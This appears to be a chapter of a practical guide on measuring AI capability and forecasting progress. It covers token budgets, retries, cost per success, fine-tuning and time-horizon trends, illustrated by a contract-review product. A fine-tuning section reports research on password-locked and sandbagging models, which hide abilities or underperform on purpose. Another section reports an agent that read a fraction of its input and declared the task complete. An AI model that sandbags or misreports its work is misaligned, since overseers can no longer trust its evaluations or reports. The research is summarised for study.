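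A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and makes a model's time horizon look shorter. AISI estimated horizons for its cybersecurity tasks at an 80% success rate. For the best current models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. (These figures are not comparable with METR's 50% horizons.)

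The token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every eight months at the smaller budget, a trend 60% steeper would double them every five months.

Newer models usually did better with large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. They did not always use fewer tokens, and they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. The contract team should compare models contract by contract, because a new model might raise the overall score and still fail on agreements that the old one handled well.

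More inference compute can partly make up for using a weaker model, but it takes a lot. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, found that models trained with more compute scored higher at every inference budget. Making up for a tenfold reduction in training compute took about 25 times as much inference compute.

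MIRI found no consistent trend over time in how much models gain per extra token, whereas AISI reports that newer models gain more. AISI's pattern was clear on only three of six benchmarks (the cybersecurity puzzles, FrontierMath and TerminalBench), so the trend may well depend on the kind of task.

### Repeated attempts and checkers

In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, allowing more than one answer per run raised success by 6 to 17 points on all five main benchmarks. Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no significant difference to eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

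A product might gain less, because the study counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, even if the model had no way to identify it. For runs without feedback, scoring only the first or last answer lowered success on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Success did not change on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct answer kept it.

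Suppose the contract assistant has a 30% chance of correctly explaining how a difficult indemnity affects the liability cap, and the team runs it five times. The chance that all five attempts fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one is right is about 83%. The product succeeds 83% of the time if a reliable checker picks out a correct answer, but only 30% of the time, at five times the cost of a single run, if it picks one of the five at random.

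Most real checkers fall in between. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 20% of wrong ones, and the product delivers the first answer it accepts. With five attempts, the client would get a correct answer 64% of the time, a wrong one 30% of the time, and nothing 6% of the time. Even unlimited attempts would raise the success rate only to 68%. A METR review of ways to measure agents' ability cites research that found a similar limit in practice. On tasks without automatic checkers, common ways of choosing among answers stopped improving results after several hundred attempts.

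Voting doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, because on a yes-or-no question it helps only if the model is already right more often than not. If each attempt to decide whether the cap applies is right 30% of the time, a majority of five will be right only 16% of the time. At 70% per attempt, the majority will be right 84% of the time.

All these figures assume that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. If the assistant instead gets the same 30% of questions right every time and always fails on the rest, repeating them doesn't help. The team can check this by looking at how consistent its earlier repeated runs were on each contract.

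McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. They counted the ten as a success if any run solved the task, so the figures again assume a perfect checker. Ten runs raised success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where success meant scoring above the median. Gains on the other three benchmarks were 3 to 6 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs beat one only when the total budget was at least 23 million tokens, because each run needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, the three newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, although that result rests on only twelve problems.

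Small models may gain even less. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tested small models that wrote several candidate plans before acting. With more plans, the success rate rose proportionally less than the cost, and an agent without the separate planning stage did better with far fewer tokens.

A product can combine several answers instead of choosing one. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) gives another agent tools to search the full records of all the attempts, so it can take the best parts of each. This method outperformed all the others in the comparison across six benchmarks and three models.

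Combining the results of several runs suits contract review, where each run produces a list of clauses. If a single run finds a particular problem clause 70% of the time, at least one of three independent runs will find it 97% of the time. But if each run also raises a different false alarm, the merged list will contain three, and the team's test allows only two, so the list still needs checking.

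### Cost per success

Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For a single task, this equals the average cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. Suppose the contract team tries three budgets:

| Average spending per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success | Cost per success if a lawyer spends $30 checking each attempt |
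|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 5% | $20 | $620 |
| $3 | 30% | $10 | $110 |
| $10 | 50% | $20 | $80 |

Spending $3 gives the lowest cost per success, although $10 gives the highest success rate. AISI and Irregular found the same pattern on difficult cybersecurity tasks, where the cost per success fell and then rose as the budget grew. A very small budget ends most runs before they can succeed, while a very large one mostly prolongs runs that have already gone wrong.

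With an automatic checker, the team would do better to make three independent attempts at $3 each than one attempt at $10. The three attempts cost $9 in total and have a 66% chance of producing at least one correct answer, compared with 50% for the single attempt.

In the last column, where a lawyer has to read every attempt, failed attempts are expensive and the $10 setting becomes the cheapest. In this example, that is true whenever a check costs more than $7.50. METR advises including every cost when measuring spending, not just the model's. Cost per success also leaves out any harm a failure causes beyond the money spent on it, such as when a client signs a contract with no liability cap. For such a client, going from 95% to 100% reliability may be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%.

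Individual runs can be inexpensive. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

### Why agents stop with budget left

A larger token budget helps only if the agent uses it, and agents often don't. McFadyen and colleagues found that models without feedback used up their budget in about a third of runs on TerminalBench but in less than 8% of runs on the other four main benchmarks. The harness stopped the remaining runs when a second model judged that the agent kept giving essentially the same answer. More tokens make no difference if a model has settled on an answer and gets no feedback that the answer is wrong.

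An agent may stop early even when told that its work is inadequate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 in model credits to answer each of two research questions. In both runs, the agent could see how much it had spent, and its instructions encouraged it to use the rest. Both runs finished with less than half the money spent, even though the agent's own automated reviewers had rejected every draft.

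Judging by the logs, the agents seem to have committed to a method too early. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on its approach after five. When reviewers criticised the research, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in Codex reproduced nearly all of these failures, so the harness was probably not the main cause. But five runs, two of them pilots, are too few to show how common the problem is.

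Other agents make the opposite mistake. In Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues' *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), ten models each had 5 million tokens to process millions of short texts. Of 60 runs, 21 hit the limit, eight of them without delivering the required file. In another run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read only the first 49 lines of the input, despite a notice that there were more, and reported the task complete with 99% of its budget left.

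Agents are also bad at estimating how much work remains. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) paused recorded runs at every step and asked the model how much more of its budget it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. They tested five models in four settings, and in all 20 combinations the models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, models usually recognised the failure only in the last fifth of the run. Stopping a run when the model declared the task impossible still saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but it lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

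The contract team can rely less on the model for this by having the harness keep a list of clauses and continue the review until each has an entry, which prevents early stopping. The harness can also save findings as the assistant makes them and reserve the last 10% of tokens for the report, so a run that reaches the limit still produces something useful.

### When fine-tuning draws out ability

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on examples of good answers. It can teach a model something new, or it can draw out an ability that the model has but doesn't show when prompted. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with translation. A model that translates French well when told to imitate a professional translator already had the ability, whereas one that needs a French–English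 dictionary in the prompt got the ability from the prompt.

Researchers normally can't tell whether fine-tuning has revealed an ability or taught it, because they don't know what the model could do before. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by hiding abilities themselves:

1. They trained a model with about 7 billion parameters to do a task well, such as writing code.
2. They then trained a copy to answer that well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model.
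3. They fine-tuned this locked model on a few good answers, without using the password.
4. They compared its new performance with what it could do when given the password.

A single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability when the task required a long answer, as in programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Examples from one group of problems also unlocked ability on others, and sometimes unlocked skills hidden behind a different password.

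If many of the examples were wrong, or were answers the model couldn't imitate well, the model performed below its real ability however many examples the researchers used. When the researchers had only poor examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the model's ability, as long as the examples were not too poor.

These experiments suggest that fine-tuning helps when a model can do a task but has learned to respond differently. Fine-tuning can change that habit, which prompts have to work around. The result might not fully apply to abilities that nobody has deliberately hidden, since a lock added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove by more fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also doesn't show how much a model would gain from better tools or a better harness.

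*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studied models that deliberately underperform, found that training a model to stop refusing harmful requests was not enough to reveal its hidden abilities. It also warns that a model might stop underperforming only on tasks where it can tell that it may be in training.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) changed models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, but not their weights. On eleven password-locked models, this worked as well as fine-tuning. On three locked models that other researchers released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the hidden ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes fine-tuning on correct examples as the most widely adopted approach.

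The amount of a model that fine-tuning has to change may show whether it revealed an existing behaviour or taught a new one. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 to express distress, which it was already known to do in some circumstances. It also trained the model in two behaviours it had no known tendency towards: answering English questions in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence. Distress required changing only 5% of the parameters in a small trainable add-on, while the other two required at least 25%. All three behaviours were habits rather than skills, so the method might work less well for something like legal reasoning. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives a mathematical framework for the same distinction.

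As a rougher test, a product team can look at how many examples the improvement takes. If ten good reviews produce most of it, the model probably had the ability already. If performance keeps rising over hundreds of examples, the model may be learning something new, although the multiple-choice results show that even a hidden ability can need that many.

The contract assistant's team would most likely use fine-tuning to address the five reasoning errors in the assistant's first test. If the model explains indemnities correctly when asked about one clause at a time but gets them wrong in a full review, fine-tuning on good reviews might help. The team should try better instructions first, since they are faster to change and also work on models the team cannot retrain. Fine-tuning will not help with the eight failures caused by missing documents.

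### Fine-tuning compared with a newer general model

Fine-tuning saves the most money on large, repetitive jobs. One task in *Agent in a Bottle* was to classify how well 2.6 million products matched shoppers' searches. Running Claude Opus 5 on every item would have cost about $17,000. When Opus 5 instead worked as an agent that built a cheaper solution, such as a small trained model or an ordinary program, the job cost about $26, but the score fell from 0.61 to 0.50. On a task of extracting product details, this approach kept over 95% of the original score and cost about $31 instead of about $28,000.

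Only six of the 60 runs did that well, keeping at least 95% of the original score. Sonthalia and colleagues also tried a simple, fixed recipe. They had an inexpensive general model label as many examples as the same token budget allowed, then fine-tuned two very small models on the labels. The better of the two beat the agents' solutions in 31 of the 60 runs, so a team with this kind of workload may want to start with that recipe.

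Contract review has far fewer items, and good examples cost much more. Suppose the team reviews 5,000 contracts a year at $1 each, and fine-tuning a small model would cut that to 10 cents, saving $4,500 a year. If 300 good example reviews each take a lawyer half an hour at $100 an hour, the examples alone cost $15,000.

The saving may not last long enough to repay that. If prices keep falling about tenfold a year, a newer general model might do the same reviews for about 10 cents within a year, without fine-tuning. To switch, the team would mainly need to rerun its tests and adjust its instructions.

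No provider can withdraw a fine-tuned model with downloadable weights. But the model doesn't improve when newer ones come out, so the team would have to fine-tune again on a newer base to keep up. Fine-tuning for quality is therefore easiest to justify when the current general model fails at something important, better instructions and tools don't fix it, and the product can't wait for the next model. Even after the model is replaced, the lawyers' examples remain useful, because the team can use them to train its successor or to test any general model that might replace it.

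## Forecasting what the next models will do

Fine-tuning is worth less if a general model will soon do the same job, so the contract team needs a rough idea of when that will happen. Because nobody publishes forecasts of when models will be able to review supply agreements, the team has to start from a general trend and estimate what it means for its own task.

### From a time horizon to a date

Time horizons are the easiest trend to use for predicting a date, because they have grown at a fairly steady exponential rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 50% horizon on its tasks doubled about every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. If a task takes a person T hours and the model's horizon is H hours and doubles every d months, the horizon will reach T in d × log₂(T/H) months.

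Suppose a security firm wants an agent to do a job that takes a human expert 16 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months for its cybersecurity tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In AISI's study of token budgets, the best models had an 80% horizon of about 2 hours at that limit. At that rate, getting from 2 hours to 16 would take three doublings, or about 14 months.

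With 50 million tokens per task, the same study put the horizon at about 14 hours. That is only a fifth of a doubling short of 16, so the wait is less than a month. The models are the same in both forecasts, and only the test of today's model has changed. Other inputs matter too:

| Illustrative assumptions | Doublings needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2-hour horizon, doubling every 4.7 months | 3 | 14 months |
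| The same, but doubling every 8 months | 3 | 24 months |
| The same as the first row, but the job takes 80 hours | 5.3 | 25 months |
| 14-hour horizon, doubling every 4.7 months | 0.2 | Under 1 month |

The 80-hour row applies if the 16-hour figure came from someone who knows the client's systems well. A skilled newcomer might need 80 hours or more for the same work, and the newcomer's time is the one to use. When METR compared people fixing issues in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times.

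The 14-hour horizon is less certain than the 2-hour one. When AISI published its doubling time, its longest task was 12 hours long. Without the 2.5-million-token limit, the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. A firm that can afford 50 million tokens per job would learn more by trying the current model on a few real jobs. Even an agent with an 80% horizon of 16 hours would fail about one in five jobs of that length.

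The doubling time also depends on the test. METR found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on its own tasks for models from 2024. One possible reason is that the benchmark's time estimates came from people imagining how long the work would take a maintainer. Even a new version of the same test can change the trend. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models' horizons on two versions of METR's test and found a slope of about 1.2 on a logarithmic scale, so a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. A team that joins the two series without adjusting will see a speed-up caused by the change of test. None of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's data had a METR horizon, so a team using one of them would have to rely on a different model's figure.

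### From a team's own past scores

The contract team can't take a starting horizon from tests of software work, but it can measure its own trend by testing older, still-available models on its 50 tuning contracts with the same harness and token limit.

Suppose four successive models, released at equal intervals, pass 30, 35, 39 and 43 of 50 contracts, or 60%, 70%, 78% and 86%. A straight line through the first and last scores rises by almost 9 points per model. It predicts 95% for the next model and an impossible 103% for the one after.

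A better method is to extrapolate the odds of success, p/(1 − p), which can rise forever without taking p above 100%. Here the odds rose from 1.5 to 6.1, growing by a factor of about 1.6 with each model. If that continues, the next three models will score about 91%, 94% and 96%. If the lawyers want 95%, the team will need the third model under this forecast, whereas under the straight-line forecast the next model would be just about good enough.

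Neither forecast is precise. With 50 contracts, the 95% interval around a score of 86% extends about 10 points either way, which is more than the expected gain from the next model. The team also tuned its harness on the current model, which may have lowered the older models' scores and made progress look faster than it was. Some of the seven remaining failures may come from missing documents, which a better model won't fix.

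Recent scores deserve the most weight in a forecast. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared methods of using past benchmark scores to predict those in the next period. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, using the latest score as the prediction gave an average error 45.1% lower than using the average of all past scores. At monthly intervals, methods that also modelled the trend were more accurate still. The contract team could therefore use a baseline forecast that the next model will score the same as the current one, and check whether its extrapolations would have been more accurate for the models it has already tested.

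### Benchmark forecasts with weak and strong elicitation

A public benchmark has many more past scores to work with. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of using them, and applied this one to agents:

1. Take each model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The rating depends on which models it beats.
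2. Fit a straight line to the leading models' ratings by release date, and extend it to the date of interest.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve relating ratings to benchmark scores, and read off the score for the predicted rating.

In tests on six question-answering benchmarks, which used earlier models to predict later ones, the method's typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. A version that replaced Elo with a combined benchmark score did slightly better, but the necessary data was missing for many leading models. Some of the tests covered only two months, so they are weak evidence of the method's accuracy over a year.

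Pimpale and colleagues then made two kinds of forecast for January 2026. The low-elicitation forecast used results from one simple harness with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results on public leaderboards, where teams had tuned their harnesses to the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

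Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores reached by the end of 2025 and the median predictions of 421 people surveyed around the start of that year. Most respondents were fairly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation | Survey median | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
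| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 matches human experts) | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecast was 6 points too high for software repair and 16 points too low for cybersecurity. The RE-Bench forecast was far too low, but it was based on scores that METR had put little effort into eliciting, and the actual result covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they had not accounted for models trained to use more inference compute.

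The actual scores are the best anyone reported, so they can't show whether the low-elicitation forecasts were right. A team with a simple harness might have scored close to 54% on SWE-bench Verified, or much higher. Pimpale and colleagues expected well-elicited agents to reach 90% around March 2026 and agents in the simple harness to reach it in January 2028, 22 months later. A product team that relies only on the first date is assuming that its harness will be as good as the best on the leaderboard.

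### The forecasting record

Forecasts of this kind have needed frequent revision. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cybersecurity horizon was doubling every 8 months, a rate that would multiply it by 2.8 in a year. In February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would multiply the horizon by 5.9 in a year. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially outperformed both trends.

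The February estimate did not depend on any single model, since leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's software results since late 2024 imply a similar doubling time, 4.2 months. But AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token limit, so the test could show that the model was above the trend but not by how much. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it cautions that its fitted curve is not a prediction.

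Models can also change between new releases. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by the middle of that year, but it reached only 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75% as more data came in. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than the scenario had assumed.

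The same group has since moved its forecasts the other way. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches this level when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) described two large weaknesses in using METR's time horizons to forecast when an automated coder will arrive. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, and people disagree strongly about whether the horizon's doubling time will shorten as models improve. The group added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue, and its forecast dates moved only slightly.

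Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

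All of the group's forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Their methods give central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly and call their explanation of the August model's error highly preliminary, so this forecast may well change too.

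If the acceleration is real and extends to the security firm's kind of work, past doubling times overstate how long the firm would have to wait. At twice the pace, its 14-month wait would be seven months. But METR's estimate concerns one company, and progress in one field may not carry over to another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that extrapolating a trend assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Agreement between several independent trends justifies more confidence, although a breakthrough could still disrupt all of them at once.

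A product team is better off forecasting a range than a date, and redoing the forecast whenever a major model comes out. Only three months after its first estimate, AISI changed the figure from 8 months to 4.7, which took ten months off the illustrative forecast.

### Reliability, speed and single tasks

A product usually needs a model to succeed more than half the time. In METR's 2025 data, 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at about the same rate. At 4.7 months per doubling, a fivefold difference means that models reach 80% success on a given task about 11 months after they reach 50%.

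METR did not have enough data to measure 95% horizons with confidence, but its S-shaped curve implies a rough figure. The log-odds of 95% success are 2.1 times those of 80%, so if the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, the 95% horizon is about one-thirtieth (5^2.1 ≈ 30). Models would then reach 95% success on tasks of a given length almost two years after reaching 50%. GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, would have a 95% horizon of under five minutes. The real figure could be quite different, since some failures, such as a tool timing out, depend little on the length of the task.

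None of these trends measures how fast the model itself works. A better model may be slower because it reasons for longer, and a smaller new model that only matches today's score may be faster. If lawyers need a report within five minutes, the team has to time each new model.

Performance on one narrow task is also harder to predict than an average. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work by David Owen that could predict overall scores on a large collection of tasks but not scores on individual ones. In an average, tasks that improve unexpectedly offset tasks that don't, but a product that does only one task depends on that task alone. AISI even found that new models do worse than their predecessors on some tasks.

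Some sudden jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a contract has ten problem clauses and the assistant passes only if it finds all ten. If it finds each clause 90% of the time, independently of the others, it passes 35% of the time. At 95% per clause it passes 60% of the time, and at 98%, 82%. Small, steady gains per clause therefore look like a sudden jump in the pass rate. The team should record how many clauses each model finds as well as whether it passes, then forecast the per-clause rate and calculate the pass rate from it.

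### Price

If a model can already do the job but is too expensive, the team can forecast separately when it will become affordable. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In one case, the price of answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy fell from about $0.30 per question in January 2025 to $0.0004 in less than 18 months.

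Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year for game-based puzzles. They fell at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

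Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Other reasonable ways of handling errors in the capability scores gave annual falls of roughly 29% to 59%. Zhu measured list prices per token across the whole market at a constant level of capability, while Roodman and Bye followed only the cheapest way to get a particular result. A cheap model that uses few tokens therefore affects Roodman and Bye's measure much more than Zhu's. Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen, but had token counts for only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices, too few to test Epoch's result.

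For a contract review that costs $1 today, the different rates give very different prices in a year:

| Annual fall, if it lasts all year | Price of the same review |
|---|---|
| 75-fold (performance first reached recently) | About 1 cent |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye's average) | 8 cents |
| 4.7-fold (performance first reached two years ago) | 21 cents |
| 40% (Zhu's main estimate) | 60 cents |

The team would get little of this saving if it kept its present model. Zhu found that models already on sale became only about 7% cheaper per year, and that nearly all of the fall came from new models offering more capability at a similar price. The fall was also uneven, with half of it coming in February and September 2025 and no measurable fall from January to July 2026. A budget that assumes a smooth monthly decline could be wrong for half a year at a time.

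A product that always needs the best model may see its costs rise. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running the leading models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold. If a lawyer's check still costs $30 per report, even a free model would save the contract team only the $1 it pays for the model.

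## Deciding whether to build now, build ahead, pilot or wait

The contract team now has a test score and a rough forecast, and it has four options. It can build now and sell a product that works on the current model. It can build ahead, designing for a task that the current model does badly but a later one should do well. It can run a pilot, a small trial that is easy to abandon, or it can wait. Experienced people recommend each of these, often with different products in mind.

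### Building for the model six months away

The best-known advice to build ahead comes from Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. In a February 2026 interview transcribed by Versolexis, he said that Anthropic builds for "the model six months from now", and that startups should do the same by looking for something the model does poorly today and expecting it to improve. In *Head of Claude Code*, a Lenny's Newsletter interview from the same month, he said that the product "clicks" when the better model comes out, according to the transcript on Versolexis.

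The best argument for this is that if a product takes months to build, today's leading model will probably be overtaken before the product launches. Any feature built only to work around that model's weaknesses may be useless by then. Cherny estimates that scaffolding improves performance by perhaps 10–20%, depending on the domain, and that the next model wipes out the gain. A team that spends those months learning what users want and collecting test cases can switch to the new model as soon as it appears, while a competitor that waited is just starting.

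Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of the finance-software company Ramp, describes a similar policy in Anthropic's *Office Hours*. Ramp aims three to six months ahead because a product designed for today's models might be too late by the time it ships. It has repeatedly removed parts of its harnesses after improvements in the models made them unnecessary. His colleague Austin Ray calls this a bet on speed, since the parts that help most now soon become old code that slows the team down.

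At AISI's doubling time for cybersecurity tasks, the length of task a model can handle would grow about 2.4-fold in six months. A team could therefore reasonably build ahead for a task twice as long as the model can handle now. If the task is eight times as long, the team needs enough money to survive more than a year of poor results.

Cherny also had an advantage that most startups lack. He says Anthropic had long bet on coding, so it was training its models to get better at what his product did. The contract team doesn't know whether anyone is training the next model to negotiate. Even Cherny did not expect most of his bets to succeed, and most of the prototypes he built in his first month at Anthropic never shipped.

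### Altman's warning about a model's limits

In early 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently told entrepreneurs that building around GPT-4's limitations would be a mistake because GPT-5 would fix most of them, according to *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, an essay by Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School in One Useful Thing. *Pushing the Frontier* (Pike, 2024) quotes a blunter warning from Altman to startups that make small improvements to GPT-4 and assume the models will stay much the same: "We're gonna steamroll you."

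Pike's example of such a product is a tool that tidies a model's output into JSON, a standard data format. Once models could produce clean JSON themselves, nobody needed the tool. A company like this sells a fix for a flaw in another developer's model, and that developer has a strong reason to fix the flaw itself.

Altman's warning is about what to avoid, so a team can follow it without betting on a future model. The team can sell something useful today, as long as customers would still want it if the model were much better. Pike quotes a test for this from Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, which is to ask a company whether a 100-fold improvement in the model would excite it. If the contract assistant's main selling point is that it corrects misread indemnities, a much better general chatbot would remove the reason to buy it. But if the assistant holds the client's past agreements, negotiating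 positions and approval steps, a better model would make it more valuable.

The warning is less useful as a guide to timing. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about a year and a half after Altman's remark. A startup that did nothing about GPT-4's weaknesses until then would have given its customers a worse product the whole time. It also couldn't have planned around the date with much confidence. In July 2024, Pike collected remarks from OpenAI's technology chief and a well-connected investor that implied the next big jump would come around December 2025 or in early 2026. He expected smaller improvements much sooner.

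Altman and Cherny also work for companies that sell models and profit when developers attempt more ambitious things with them. Pike takes into account Altman's habit of promoting future models but still thinks the risk is real.

### Shipping only what works now

Better models don't help equally with every task, as the technology analyst Benedict Evans argued in *Are better models better?* in January 2025. A better image generator makes better pictures. A draft email with a mistake is still useful, because the user can see the mistake and fix it. But some tasks have only right and wrong answers, and a user who can't tell whether the model's answer is right must do the work again.

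Evans asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, how many elevator operators worked in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982. ChatGPT got it wrong, even after Evans gave it the census document and told it where to look. A better model might be more likely to get the number right, but Evans would still have had to check.

GPT-4o is more than two years old, and a current agent might well find this number. The contract team still has to decide whether to check each report, but it can calculate when checking is worth the money. Suppose a lawyer's check costs $30 and always catches a faulty report, while a faulty report that nobody catches costs the client $1,000 on average. Skipping the check makes sense only if fewer than 3% of reports are faulty. Improving from 80% to 90% correct reports helps, but the lawyer still has to read every report, so most of the saving comes only when the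 assistant passes 97%.

A team that sells unchecked reviews because it expects the next model to be good enough is betting that the model will reach that threshold. The team would also struggle to tell whether the model had reached it, because measuring a success rate near 97% to within 2 percentage points takes about 280 test contracts and the team has only 73.

For this reason, the team might start with work where mistakes are easy to see, or put the model inside ordinary software that limits the damage. Evans thought that software development and marketing were the first fields where generative AI clearly sold because people there can usually spot errors. A product that works now also brings in money and users. Sengottuvelu is enthusiastic about future models but concedes that Ramp's product has to work today because "otherwise we won't have a business". A product that already works can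 also survive if a new model is delayed or becomes unavailable after release, as Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026.

Evans thought the problem might be temporary, because models might become right 99.99% of the time, and then it would hardly matter whether they understood the question. He also pointed out that every company selling a single-purpose AI product is betting that general models will not learn to do everything. Such a company is making that bet even if it ships for today's model.

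### The wait calculation

A wait calculation estimates whether a project would finish sooner if it started later with better technology. Mollick's essay starts with the example of a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away. Today's rockets would take 12,000 years, but a fusion-powered ship might take less than fifty, so anyone who leaves now could be overtaken by people who leave thousands of years later.

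Mollick thought he should have waited on two projects of his own. One was a board game that led teams through inventing new products. While he and a game designer were planning an improved version, GPT-4 came out and proved better than most people at generating ideas. He then built a tool that produced a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes.

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore’s Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, had already worked out the mathematics for computers. They were at the University of Arizona's observatory, and a footnote says the paper took two days to write, but the algebra is sound:

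1. Let N be the number of months a job would take at today's speed, and let speed double every T months.
2. After a wait of s months, the job takes N × 2^(−s/T) months, so the total time is s + N × 2^(−s/T).
3. At the start, each month of waiting shortens the job by about N × ln 2/T months. Waiting therefore pays only if this is more than one, which means that N is greater than T/ln 2.
4. For a longer job, the total is smallest when s = (T/ln 2) × ln(N × ln 2/T). The work itself then takes T/ln 2 months.

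For computers in 1999, T was 18 months, so waiting to buy a faster machine made sense only if the calculation would otherwise take more than 26 months. If T is 6 months, the threshold is about 8.7 months.

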